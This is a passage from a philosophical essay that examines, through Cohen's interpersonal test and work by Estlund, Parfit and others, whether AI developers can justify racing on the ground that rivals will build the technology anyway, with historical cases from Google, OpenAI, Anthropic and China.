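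His main example is a pair of brothers. Paul earns about $30,000 a year running a small restaurant, which he enjoys. Peter keeps house for them both, finds it burdensome and would like to be a musician. Paul dreams of working as a doctor in a poor area, and if he had only himself to consider, he would do it for about what he earns now. But he thinks it would be unfair to take up an even better life while Peter's stays the same, and he would need $100,000 a year to let Peter pursue music too. The poor therefore get their doctor only if he earns far more than they do. Estlund argued that it would be strange to condemn Paul in the name of fraternity, because that would put fellow citizens in general ahead of an actual brother.

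In Estlund's shorter examples, Mary wants higher pay to send her children to college, and Carl will take the more productive job only if it lets him keep his ageing mother in her own home. Estlund thought it very hard to say which of these people ask for too much. He also thought Cohen was wrong to measure the prerogative against the inequality of Britain at the time. The question, he argued, was how much inequality such motives would produce in a society that was already just.

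Estlund agreed with Cohen that a just society would condemn unbridled selfishness. Paul can pass the test, because if a patient asks why he won't come for less, he can tell her about Peter. Estlund's cases therefore add to the answers a speaker might give, but the speaker still has to give one. They are a stronger objection to Cohen's further claim that people wholly committed to helping the worst off would not need special incentives.

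A company might say it has to keep racing for the sake of its staff, and a government might say the same about its citizens. These reasons are **agent-relative**, meaning they are tied to whoever has them. A lower risk of catastrophe is an **agent-neutral** reason, the same for everyone. Estlund wrote about individuals, but it is hard to deny that a government may give its own citizens' interests some extra weight. The company's claim is weaker, since its engineers can usually find other work and its investors chose to risk their money.

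The difficulty for both claims is that a developer that builds a dangerous system exposes strangers to harm, whereas the people in Estlund's examples only decline to do more good unless certain conditions are met. If Paul stays in his restaurant, the poor are no worse off than before. Carl may turn down a useful job that would not pay for his mother's care, but he may not pay for her care by storing explosives in the cellar of a block of flats. A developer could reply that building the system makes everyone safer, but it would then be returning to the agent-neutral argument and no longer relying on what it owes its staff.

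### Offers and entitlements

Frye (2017), in *Incentives, Offers, and Community*, objected that Cohen had conflated demanding higher pay with being offered it. Frye argued that offered incentives are compatible with community and even promote it, because they express the ideal of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage.

An invented case shows the appeal of this. A village's only dentist works four days a week and has never asked for a rise. Her neighbours want a fifth day and offer her well above the usual rate for it. If she accepts, it would be absurd to compare her to a kidnapper.

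Cohen could answer that his question never depended on a demand. The villagers can still ask why the dentist wouldn't work the fifth day at the usual rate. She probably has a good reply, such as that four days of dentistry are enough for anyone. If she doesn't, the friendliness of the negotiation doesn't make up for it. Frye's distinction is still useful because it shows that not everyone who responds to an incentive is holding out for it.

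It also suggests asking what happens to people who say no to racing. If the villagers withdraw their offer, they still have a dentist four days a week, but parents who reject the kidnapper's terms don't get their child back. Someone who would prefer that nobody built the technology is closer to the parents, since she can't decline and go back to a world without the race. Developers could make real offers. A developer that publicly promises to stop if named rivals do the same has made a **conditional commitment**, and a rival that turns it down is no worse off than before.

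Jan Narveson rejected the demand for justification. In the 1970s he had made much the same criticism of Rawls as Cohen, in a short dialogue that Cohen quotes in his book. A character called Well-Off says he won't work as hard unless he gets more than Worse-Off, supposes he is just built that way, and eventually admits that he doesn't care all that much about justice. Narveson and Cohen agreed that nobody can treat equality as the starting point of justice and then hold out for a larger share. Cohen resolved the conflict by keeping equality, while Narveson (2012), in *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality*, kept the right to hold out for more.

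On his view, a productive person may set whatever terms he likes for his work, as long as he doesn't use force or fraud. Talents are simply facts about people, and people who lack them have no claim on those who have them. Narveson found the appeal to community puzzling. He pointed out that poor people are mostly trying to improve their own lot, and that few big lottery winners give nearly all their winnings back to the community.

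Narveson openly claims the entitlement that Cohen's objection had set aside, so the dispute becomes whether that claim is true. He also complains that Cohen's belief in equality rests on an intuition that, as Cohen admitted, some readers don't share. This complaint matters less for the race argument, which starts from the value of safety rather than equality.

Narveson allowed people to hold out only in exchanges that do not injure third parties. He contrasted a shop like Wal-Mart, which takes its competitors' customers by selling more cheaply, with brigands who burn people's houses down. By this standard, a developer may ruin its competitors with a better product, but a catastrophe would count as injury, as burning down houses does. Narveson didn't discuss how much risk of injury a free exchange may carry. Every driver puts strangers at some risk, so a developer who thought the chance of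 catastrophe was minute could still appeal to his principle, though this would be much harder for one who put the chance at 10%.

### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

The kidnapper's failure may look like hypocrisy. Cohen later wrote about something close to hypocrisy in *Casting the First Stone* (2006). The paper opens with a remark by Zvi Shtauber, the Israeli ambassador to Britain, who told the BBC in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked who is in a position to condemn terrorists, which is a different question from whether terrorism is wrong. In a talk on the subject, summarized in Bertram's *Terror and civil liberties* (2003), Cohen argued that people who leave others with only unacceptable means of action disqualify themselves from complaining when the others use those means.

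Philosophers now discuss this as standing to blame. Even if someone deserves blame, a particular critic may not be entitled to blame him, perhaps because the critic has done the same. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends one explanation, that hypocrites make exceptions for themselves and so implicitly deny the moral equality on which standing to blame depends. Another article, also called *Casting the first stone*, argued that Cohen himself had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation, because anger motivated him and his charge was ungrounded.

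Standing concerns the act of condemning someone, and the kidnapper condemns nobody. *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) distinguishes condemnation from merely expressing a negative moral opinion, and notes that a speaker can often avoid the charge of hypocrisy with a preface such as "I'm not in a position to criticize him, but". A preface like this would not help the kidnapper, because admitting that he is the last person who should lecture anyone about family life would not explain to the parents why he has their child.

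Hypocrisy also requires inconsistency. Rossi held in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency* that it always involves two actions or attitudes that don't fit together, as when a preacher secretly does what he condemns from the pulpit. A kidnapper who cares only about money, and says so, may be consistent and therefore not a hypocrite, but he still fails the test.

One of Rossi's examples shows why the difference matters. Jane, a hospital administrator, confesses to her cousin Wanda that she broke the rules to read the medical files of a man she wanted to date. Wanda tells her she is a terrible person, although she knows she would have done the same. Jane could fairly object that Wanda is a hypocrite, but that wouldn't justify reading the files. Similarly, a poor person who would behave like the rich if he had their money may be badly placed to blame them, but they still owe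 an answer to his question. A laboratory that answers a competitor's criticism by pointing out that the competitor is no better is making the same objection as Jane. This may silence the competitor, but anyone else can still ask the question.

Frick's *What we owe to hypocrites* (2016) discusses the "speaker-relativity of justification" in connection with contractualism, the family of moral theories that ties right and wrong to what people can justify to one another. Contractualists therefore have a particular reason to care whether a justification can depend on the speaker. In Cohen's test, the justification depends on whose conduct the argument predicts, whereas a charge of hypocrisy depends on how the critic's own conduct compares with what he criticizes.

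Failing the test doesn't show that anyone has a bad character. Cohen remarked that rich people may benefit from a practice they have little occasion to reflect on. A conscientious engineer may work for a company whose plans she couldn't justify to the public, and an unscrupulous engineer may present an argument that passes.

### Who has to answer whom?

Cohen's Martians and the gnomes of Zurich both stand outside a justificatory community, the Martians because they refuse to answer and the gnomes because nobody would think it proper to ask them. Cohen added that we should not need to placate members of our own community, and that if their demands are justified, we should meet them for that reason. He left the boundaries open and didn't write about AI, so we have to work out separately how his categories apply to developers.

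The clearest case is a company and the public of its own country. The company operates under laws the public makes, and it may ask for permits, contracts and protection from foreign spies. Cohen noticed that many rich people in Britain were eager to appeal to community when the poor became militant. He joked that perhaps they thought belonging to the same community was a one-way relation. The company is in the same position if it asks its fellow citizens to trust it and then tells them its plans are none of their business.

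Competitors usually owe each other much less. A baker doesn't have to explain his prices to the baker across the road, and customers are generally better off because he doesn't. But when a company cites a competitor's conduct to persuade the public, that conduct becomes part of an argument about policy. If both companies are in the same country, the public can ask each to explain itself, even if neither owes the other an explanation. If the competitor is abroad, the public is in roughly the position Wilson's government was in with the bankers.

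Hostile states are closer to Martians. Cohen wrote a reply for the Lithuanian independence leaders that copies the Soviet generals' argument: bloodshed should be avoided; if you intervene, we will persist anyway, and there will be bloodshed; so you should not intervene. Either side might feel no duty to explain itself. If both felt that duty, Cohen wrote, each would try to show that the other's prediction *should* be false, whether or not it was true.

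Rawls doubted that people in different states could feel close enough to support something as demanding as the difference principle. Community in Cohen's sense requires less closeness, since he said citizens need not have warm feelings for each other. A more serious obstacle between enemies is that either may lie. That risk gives a government reason to check its rival's answers, but not to stop asking. A government that only tries to predict its rival also gives up any chance of changing the rival's mind by argument.

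That leaves people abroad who bear the risk without taking part in the rivalry, such as the civil servant in Uruguay. She has no vote in the countries where the developers work. Cohen discussed a 1943 American advertisement that invited civilians to write to a prisoner of war and explain why they had not bought war bonds. "Dear Joe," one attempt begins, "the old topcoat was getting kind of threadbare". Cohen thought the advertisement worked partly because it brought the reader face to face with Joe. It also worked because the two belonged to the same community and were engaged in the same war, in which Joe had given far more.

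A developer might find a letter to the civil servant just as awkward to write, but they share no such enterprise. Awkwardness alone doesn't prove much either. Cohen observed that it might be harder to defend the size of the Sunday *New York Times* while standing in a majestic forest, and we don't owe trees an explanation. The civil servant's claim to an explanation needs some other basis, and the danger to her seems enough. If a stranger points a loaded gun towards her, she can ask him why without first showing that they are fellow citizens. Someone who thinks that community requires shared institutions will disagree. A government that takes this view can still give her reasons to put up with what it is building, as the kidnapper gives the parents reasons to pay, but it can't also claim to be building on her behalf.

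## Who makes the premise about rivals true

If the civil servant asks a developer to explain itself, the head of a careful laboratory could reply that she should ask its rivals instead, since they are the ones who have to justify going on, if anyone does. The kidnapper who says he will not return the child unless the parents pay is announcing his own plans, but the head of the laboratory is describing other people's plans when he says that its rivals will go on if it stops.

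This is the main difference between racing and kidnapping. It supports the developer's argument, but much less so when all the developers make that argument together.

### One developer at a time

Cohen's two replies to the poor person also apply here. If the civil servant says that the rivals should not go on, the head of the laboratory can answer, "That has nothing to do with me", and add that they will go on anyway. The same answer is nonsense if she says that *his* laboratory should not go on. Cohen thought this nonsense confirmed that the question was a proper one to ask. Someone who states the premise about other people is only predicting what they will do. He may be inclined to condemn it himself, and a listener who demands that he justify it has misunderstood him. But if he states the premise about himself, he is declaring, or at least revealing, an intention.

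So a developer who speaks only of its rivals does not fail in the way the kidnapper does. The kidnapper argues from what he himself will do to what the parents should do, whereas the developer in the race argument argues from what its rivals will do to what it should do itself. The developer is therefore in the position of the parents, who have to decide how to respond to somebody else's threat.

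But parents normally pay a ransom out of their own savings. Suppose they instead emptied an account that belongs to the whole street. The neighbours might well forgive them, but they could fairly ask whether the parents had told the police, whether a smaller sum would have done, and how sure they were that the child was in danger. Saying "The kidnapper left us no choice" would only partly answer them. Similarly, a developer that builds a dangerous system because of its rivals is responding to a threat by putting other people at risk. Those people can ask how much of its work the rivals would take over, how much more careless the rivals are, and what the developer has tried besides building.

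Even with good answers to all of these, the developer has only part of a justification, since a comprehensive one would also have to cover the rivals. Estlund's later work helps describe the missing part. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his book defending very demanding theories of justice, imagined a Professor Procrastinate who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. He will not write it even if he accepts, so he probably ought to decline. Estlund called a requirement like this concessive, because it takes some wrongdoing as given. The professor ought to decline only because he is going to break his duty to accept and write.

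"We should keep building, because our rivals will go on carelessly" is also concessive, though Estlund did not discuss AI. It is more respectable than the professor's reasoning in one way. The professor concedes his own failing, so we can simply tell him to write the review, but the developer concedes its rivals' failings, which it cannot end by its own decision unless its speed is spurring them on. Still, if the developer has a duty to keep building, the duty lasts only as long as the rivals misbehave. A developer that relies on this reasoning should be glad to be rid of the duty, and if it would keep building just the same after its rivals stopped, it must be building for some other reason.

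### All of them together

Suppose the heads of all the competing laboratories, including any that states run, addressed the public together. They would say that the technology should arrive as safely as possible, that they will build it whatever the public does, and that the public should therefore help the most careful of them stay in front. The forecast, which was about the others when each spoke separately, would now be about the speakers themselves. If someone asked why they will go on, they could not answer that other people will, because those other people would be part of the group.

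Cohen's rich similarly lacked an answer when they told the poor that everyone has to accept the reality of the situation. His British academics spoke of what "academics" would do, which let them avoid the question of whether they *should* emigrate. Cohen was willing to suppose that their prediction was right and that low salaries had really disposed them to emigrate. The question still mattered if the public regarded them as fellow members of a community, who owe the rest an explanation for decisions that affect the country's welfare.

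"AI will be built anyway" is even less clear about whose choices would make it true, because it names no builder. "Academics will go abroad" at least names a group, so a listener can check whether the speaker belongs to it. The civil servant can say that AI will be built anyway innocently, since she doesn't build it. A developer who says it could mean that other companies will build AI even if this one stops, which bears on whether it should stop. Or the developer could mean that companies, including this one, will build AI whatever anybody decides. That is partly an announcement of the developer's own plans, and it would support the view that regulation is futile.

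Evidence that other companies would continue without this one does not show that AI is coming whatever anybody decides. Suppose there are five laboratories. If any one of them stopped alone, the other four would continue, but if all five stopped, nobody would continue. The head of each laboratory could then correctly predict that the other four would go on without it, but the five would be wrong to conclude that nothing can prevent the technology.

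Each person on the stage may protest that he is only one of several, but so may each member of Cohen's large band of kidnappers. Cohen reasoned that if one rich person could not justify causing a result alone, then someone who helps cause it cannot justify his part merely by saying that he is one of many. He allowed that such a person might be less responsible than someone who acted alone, but held that the person still could not say the result had nothing to do with him.

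The comparison needs adjusting, because members of a kidnapping gang work together for one ransom, while developers in a race compete. Suppose instead that one gang has the child and a rougher gang is waiting at the end of the road to seize her if the first lets her go. The first gang now has a reason for holding her that the parents could accept, at least for the night. It still has no such reason for demanding money, and the parents would expect it to call the police. A developer in this position could defend building as much as it takes to keep a more careless rival from taking over, provided it was also trying to bring in someone who could stop them both. It would need some other defence for going faster than that, or for opposing rules that would also bind the rival.

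### Torturers and surgeons

Moral philosophers disagree about whether we can infer what each member of a group may do from what the group does. Cohen referred his readers to an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on an instrument attached to one victim. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can notice, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every one of the thousand instruments. The victims suffer just as much, although no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought that each of these "harmless torturers" acts just as wrongly as he did before.

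Parfit gave two possible explanations. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, as he believed, then each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, and the total is as great as the suffering he used to inflict on one person. If it can't, the explanation has to be that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group whose members together inflict severe pain.

Parfit preferred to appeal to the group because of another case, in which only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, and the torturer turns each switch once. Parfit was inclined to think that this man also acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, and an appeal to the group does not depend on convincing them. Four years later, in the rough draft *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need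 to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

If he was right to retract, the case against a torturer has to rest on that torturer's own actions. This would not help an AI developer much. The torturers are hard to condemn individually because the effect of each is imperceptible, but a leading laboratory's contribution to the danger is large enough to assess separately.

Parfit's principle about groups applies only where the victims suffer most if every member acts. A torturer who stays at home does not leave the victims worse off, but the careful laboratory claims that its leaving would put people in more danger. If that is true, the principle does not condemn the laboratory, and we need a different comparison.

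Estlund supplied one in the story of two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless someone operates on him and stitches him up. If someone operates and nobody stitches, he will die in agony. Each doctor will go golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient. Slice ought not to cut, because nobody will stitch, and Patch has no incision to stitch. Each uses the other's absence as his excuse, and the patient dies.

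Many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the natural thoughts that a wrong requires someone to have broken an obligation and that neither doctor has broken one. He proposed keeping the judgement that something is morally wrong and giving up the idea that every wrong has an agent who was obliged to act otherwise. The doctors are under what he called a Plural Requirement to do the two acts. If Slice cuts, Patch is obliged to stitch; if Patch stitches, Slice is obliged to cut; and it ought to be the case that both do their part. Neither doctor is under the requirement alone. In *Replies to critics* (Estlund 2020), he applied the same reasoning to institutions. A society may be required to build certain institutions and comply with them, but it does not follow that it should build them if people will not comply.

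Applying the invented figures used earlier for one laboratory to two laboratories shows when racers are like the doctors. Each laboratory adds 5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe. If either stops alone, the other replaces 80% of its work at 1.5 times the risk, which adds 6 points to the 5 it already causes. The table gives the total risk in percentage points.

| | B races | B stops |
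|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 10 | 11 |
| **A stops** | 11 | 0 |

Neither laboratory should stop alone, because that would raise the risk from 10 points to 11. But if one has stopped, the other clearly ought to stop too, and it would be best if both did, so all three of Estlund's conditions hold.

If one laboratory stops alone and the other takes over only half of the work, the total falls to 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 points. Each laboratory then reduces the risk by stopping, whatever the other does, and the risk is highest when both race. Parfit's principle applies again, and neither laboratory can excuse itself on grounds of safety by citing what the other would do. Each therefore has a good excuse for not stopping alone only if the other would take over more than the break-even share worked out earlier, and even then the two together have no excuse.

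Slice's excuse is also weaker than it sounds. Patch's absence is a good reason not to cut, but it does not explain why Slice is on the golf course, because he would have gone there anyway. If he had scrubbed up and waited, or phoned Patch and offered to operate if Patch would stitch, he would have a much better answer for the patient's family. Estlund does not say whether Slice could have phoned. If he could have and did not bother, we can blame Slice himself, and there is less need to posit a wrong that nobody committed. The same goes for a developer that cites its rivals but has never tried to find out on what terms they would stop.

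### Are competitors a "we"?

A critic may object that the test has no one to apply to, because competing companies only react to each other, while a band of kidnappers has a plan. Cohen answered a version of this objection in a footnote. He thought reflection on the harmless torturers would show that the rich need not be an organised group for his purposes. He added that he could also describe a persuasive case of relatively unorganised kidnappers, but left out "the rococo detail".

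Parfit's fishermen can serve as the example instead. They fish separately on a large lake. Each catches more if he does not hold back, and each has only a trivial effect on the catch of any other. After a few seasons they have so few fish that they cannot feed their children. The fishermen never planned anything together, but they still caused the disaster. Their children could ask any one of them why he did not hold back.

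It is less clear who has to put this right. Writers on climate justice face the same difficulty. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* quotes the view that individuals have these duties "as members of a collective", but calls this somewhat vague.

A deeper doubt is whether anyone has to be at fault. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, called this the culprit problem and illustrated it with a case from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. Sandy, a single parent, is about to lose her home because her building will be turned into condominiums, and she can afford very little else in the area. Young argued that the owner, the landlord and the estate agent may all have done nothing blameworthy. Estlund found this persuasive about those three, but he thought readers would still wonder about officials, voters and people who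 neglected to vote. He also argued that a social structure cannot by itself warrant resentment, because a hurricane could in principle have produced the same structure, and it makes no sense to resent a hurricane. He left open whether an injustice can have no culprits at all.

One could treat the AI race as Young treats a housing shortage. The engineer says that someone else would take her job, the chief executive points to the investors, the investors point to the market, and the minister points to other countries. But a race is harder to compare to the effects of a hurricane. A storm could cause a housing shortage but not a race, which lasts only as long as people keep deciding to continue it.

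There are also few people to ask, whereas Cohen's rich were far too numerous to meet. *An easy coordination problem*, a blog post, names four men who say that AI poses a huge risk but are building it anyway: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It asks what would prevent a pause if the four talked and decided they wanted one. The post accepts that China's leader would also have to agree, and asks whether the trouble is that none of them has his phone number. Employees of different companies have already acted together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. It therefore seems fair to put the question to employees too.

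Which competitors count as "we" depends on which rivals the premise is about. Here, a group makes a premise true when it would be false if they all chose otherwise. If every American developer stopped, "other American developers will go on" would be false, but "Chinese developers will go on" might still be true. So American developers are jointly responsible for the truth of the claim about American rivals, but they are only predicting what Chinese rivals will do, as a single developer does with its rivals. Someone who wants to keep speaking of "them" can always point to rivals further away, until "we" includes every developer in the race.

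In Cohen's test, a member of the group speaks for it as "we", and any of the people on the stage could do that. So the argument doesn't require the racers to form a single agent with a will of its own.

### Cannot or will not

The racers' best reply may be that they cannot stop, a kind of answer Cohen accepted in principle. Racers can claim inability more plausibly than well-paid barristers can, so it matters exactly what they cannot do.

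Estlund warned against inferring "cannot" from "will not". He wrote that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he could easily do it. Saying that someone cannot *bring himself* to act doesn't help either. Messy Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to make himself take it to the kerb. He has no phobia or compulsion, and his selfishness does not release him from the requirement. If Nina and then Kim queue up behind Bill with the same excuse, the requirement still applies to each of them, as it would if the queue contained every human being.

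This is a good answer to anyone who says that racing is excusable because any company would do it. But it does not settle the matter. Bill, Nina and Kim can each deal with their own rubbish whatever the others do, but what a company can achieve by stopping depends on which other companies are ready to take its place, so it may be unable to do alone something that all of them could do together.

Cohen made a similar point about pay. He said that to judge how hard it would be for a talented person to accept a modest salary, we should imagine that other talented people are accepting one too. He was describing an egalitarian society, not a population in which each talented person is "a unique moral hero". Likewise, to judge whether the racers as a group could stop, we should ask how hard stopping would be for each if the others were stopping too.

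**Competition law** restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a joint pause might count as one. The law does not generally prevent a company from giving up a project by itself, so this defence applies only to stopping together. How regulators would treat a pause for safety is uncertain, but companies can try to find out. The US Justice Department, for instance, lets firms ask in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Companies can also ask legislators for an exemption, or for rules that bind all of them and make a private agreement unnecessary. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the laboratories want government-backed guidance that would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A company that presses for such rules has a fair answer to the public, but one that cites competition law while lobbying against them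 is unwilling to stop.

**Duties to shareholders** excuse less. American courts usually defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith, so a board would have considerable discretion to halt a project because it feared a catastrophe, especially since shareholders would be among the victims. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. If a company had bound itself so tightly that its directors could not lawfully stop, the public could ask why it had raised money on those terms, just as parents could reject a kidnapper's excuse that he had promised his backers a return.

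Replacement is the most serious plea, because it may well be true. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI's risks, thinks the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm. In February, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that none can do so alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would immediately remove its chief executive. NDTV's *AI arms race is Russian roulette with humanity, warns top researcher* reports him adding that some of them had said this in public and others had told him privately.

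A chief executive could announce tomorrow that her company will stop, but if the board dismissed her and appointed someone keener, the company would go on. The prospect of losing her job doesn't make her unable to act, but her inability to stop the company if she is replaced is a real limit on what she can do. She is in much the same position as George with his job offer. The investors who would dismiss her can't make the same plea, because they could keep her. If they say that other investors would then move their money to a rival, they are making another prediction about what others will do, and the interpersonal test applies to them too.

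The available evidence suggests that companies can stop for a while. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks, at some expense, to tighten security and run more safety tests on a model that was extremely good at hacking. Axios quoted Altman, who was still in his post, on the incident that he said had forced OpenAI to pause training. But pausing for a few weeks is very different from stopping for good, and future pauses may set a company back further. 80,000 Hours argued that once AI systems do all the work of AI research, a company that pauses for a month could fall several months behind.

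Commenters on *An easy coordination problem* doubted that chief executives have much power. One described the power of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as borrowed and perhaps conditional on progress in AI, so they might lose it by trying to stop. This is a strong reason to think that one of them would fail alone, but a weaker reason to think that all of them would fail together, because investors would have less reason to dismiss a chief executive for pausing if competitors had paused too. New companies might still enter, so a joint pause would probably need governments to enforce it.

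If Russell is right about what the chief executives want, the laboratories' position is closer to an assurance game than to the classic prisoner's dilemma Axios called it. The executives would then be right to say that none of them can safely stop first. But if they all tell the public this, they are in effect saying that they have not yet arranged to stop together, and the public could ask what they have done to arrange it.

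These arguments are weaker when a government makes them, because it has no shareholders and can change its own competition law. Since it could remove some of the obstacles that companies cite, its officials cannot treat them as fixed. 80,000 Hours reported that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, which weakens the claim that voters would replace officials who slowed it down. Officials can still argue that other governments would continue. Like the single developer's argument, this rests on a premise about somebody else's conduct, unless their own country's racing is part of the reason the other governments continue.

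## Whether developers help cause the race they cite

A developer or a government can help make the rival premise true without controlling any of its rivals. Suppose the parents in Cohen's example had sold the kidnapper his van with a fair idea of why he wanted it. He would still have chosen to take the child, and paying him might still be the best way to get the child back. But the parents could no longer tell their neighbours that they had played no part in the kidnapping.

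AI developers can similarly contribute to the race by giving rivals a motive, a method or a target. A rival has a motive if it fears what the leading developer will do with its lead, or envies the leader's income. It gets a method when the leader publishes its research, loses staff or sells a model whose answers others can copy. A demonstration gives it a target, since engineers work more confidently on something they know is possible.

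Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards safer practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead on safety. He thinks this induces other companies to do both.

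### False or compromised

If a developer's rivals would stop when it stopped, the premise that they will build the technology anyway is false. If they would now continue regardless, but only because the developer raced earlier, the premise is true but compromised as a justification.

In an invented example of the second case, a government spends $10 billion a year on AI. A foreign developer then announces a crash programme, and the government raises its spending to $40 billion, builds data centres and trains thousands of engineers. Five years later the developer considers stopping. If it did, the government would cut its spending only to $35 billion, because the data centres are already built and many careers depend on them. The developer can truthfully say that stopping would take just $5 billion a year out of the race, but if it had never started, the government would be spending $30 billion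 a year less.

A compromised premise, unlike a false one, may still give the developer a reason to build, because what it should do today depends on what its rivals will do from now on. A new chief executive who had no part in the crash programme might rightly decide to continue it. But the civil servant in Uruguay can still ask why the company raced in the first place, and the company can't answer by pointing to spending that its own programme set off.

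If a developer drew in the rivals it now cites when it last sped up, speeding up again will probably have the same effect. Each year's decision to speed up may look sensible given how advanced its rivals are, even though those decisions together brought the rivals to that point.

### When the forecast causes the race

Several writers have suggested that the race argument is self-fulfilling. This objection matters to anyone who proposes a delay, as Bradley and Saad (2025) do in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that we might badly wrong AI systems that merit moral consideration while making them safe, and that we should put off building such systems until we have resolved the ethical problems. A company may answer that others would build them in the meantime. But if every company gives this answer and refuses to wait, each confirms what the others expected.

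A bank run works the same way. Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money withdraw their own, and the bank fails. Their forecast was correct, but the bank might have survived if nobody had believed it. A pensioner with £200 in her account can fairly say that she made no difference, but a leading AI developer is more like the bank's largest depositor, who can't say that.

Developers can help cause the race they cite only if rivals' plans depend on what they expect of each other. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that states' plans do depend on this. They started from the assumptions, usual among people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. On those assumptions, a race brings a serious risk of great-power war, of losing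 control of the system, and of destroying democracy in the winning country. Informed states would therefore be in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman called a trust dilemma. In such a game, confidently announcing that the other side will race can be enough to start a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argued that a state can influence whether its opponent races, and that racing makes it more likely.

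The objection has limits. Some banks really are insolvent, and depositors who withdraw early are right. Similarly, a company may be building AI for profit and hardly care what its competitors intend. Its rivals then correctly predict its behaviour without having caused it.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace separated the fact that people are racing from the claim that their situation rewards racing. She imagined chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their playing chess doesn't make it a chess tournament, and they have misunderstood how to win. She also imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that its neighbours are hauling in horses is not a good enough reason for a city to put the biggest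 one in its own square.

Grace pointed out that people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, because the other players are supposedly too committed to stop. Both justifications require that racing actually benefits those who race. If the other cities are only mistaken about what is in the horses, someone might persuade them to stop. One could add that a city that publicly celebrates bringing in its horse makes this harder, because its neighbours will assume it knows something about the contents.

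### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The history of the American AI companies offers some evidence of how rivals react to each other. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory trying to build general AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two of them and several others announced a new laboratory, OpenAI, that December. The email became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

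In 2015, Altman and Musk were surely right that Google would keep developing AI, and they had not caused it to. But their response led to three new rivals: OpenAI and, if we count companies founded later, their colleagues' Anthropic and Musk's xAI. A Google executive who wanted to slow down in 2023 could have cited all three as evidence that others would go on anyway.

In 2017, Google researchers had also published the transformer, the neural network design that OpenAI later used for its GPT models.

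OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A year later, The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release a chatbot after hearing that Anthropic was working on one. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to set off a race. If both reports are right, OpenAI was hurrying to beat a competitor that had decided to wait. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, perhaps because OpenAI knew about the chatbot but not that Anthropic was holding it back.

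Google reacted quickly to ChatGPT. It had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not made it generally available. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and on 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, presented a new version of its search engine the next day. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

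OpenAI and Microsoft clearly affected when Google released a chatbot and how it organised its research. They much less clearly affected whether Google would build such systems at all, since it had worked on them for years. Google would not have gone back to its old caution if OpenAI had closed in the summer of 2023, because by then it had reorganised and had Microsoft to compete with. For the speed of Google's releases, the premise that it would go on anyway was probably true, but compromised because OpenAI and Microsoft had helped make it true.

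### What China wants

American developers and officials most often cite China as their rival. An American-owned company also gave China an early target. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and a very large Chinese audience followed the match. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". But China had wanted to lead in advanced technology before 2016, so AlphaGo may have done more to raise the priority of AI than to create that ambition.

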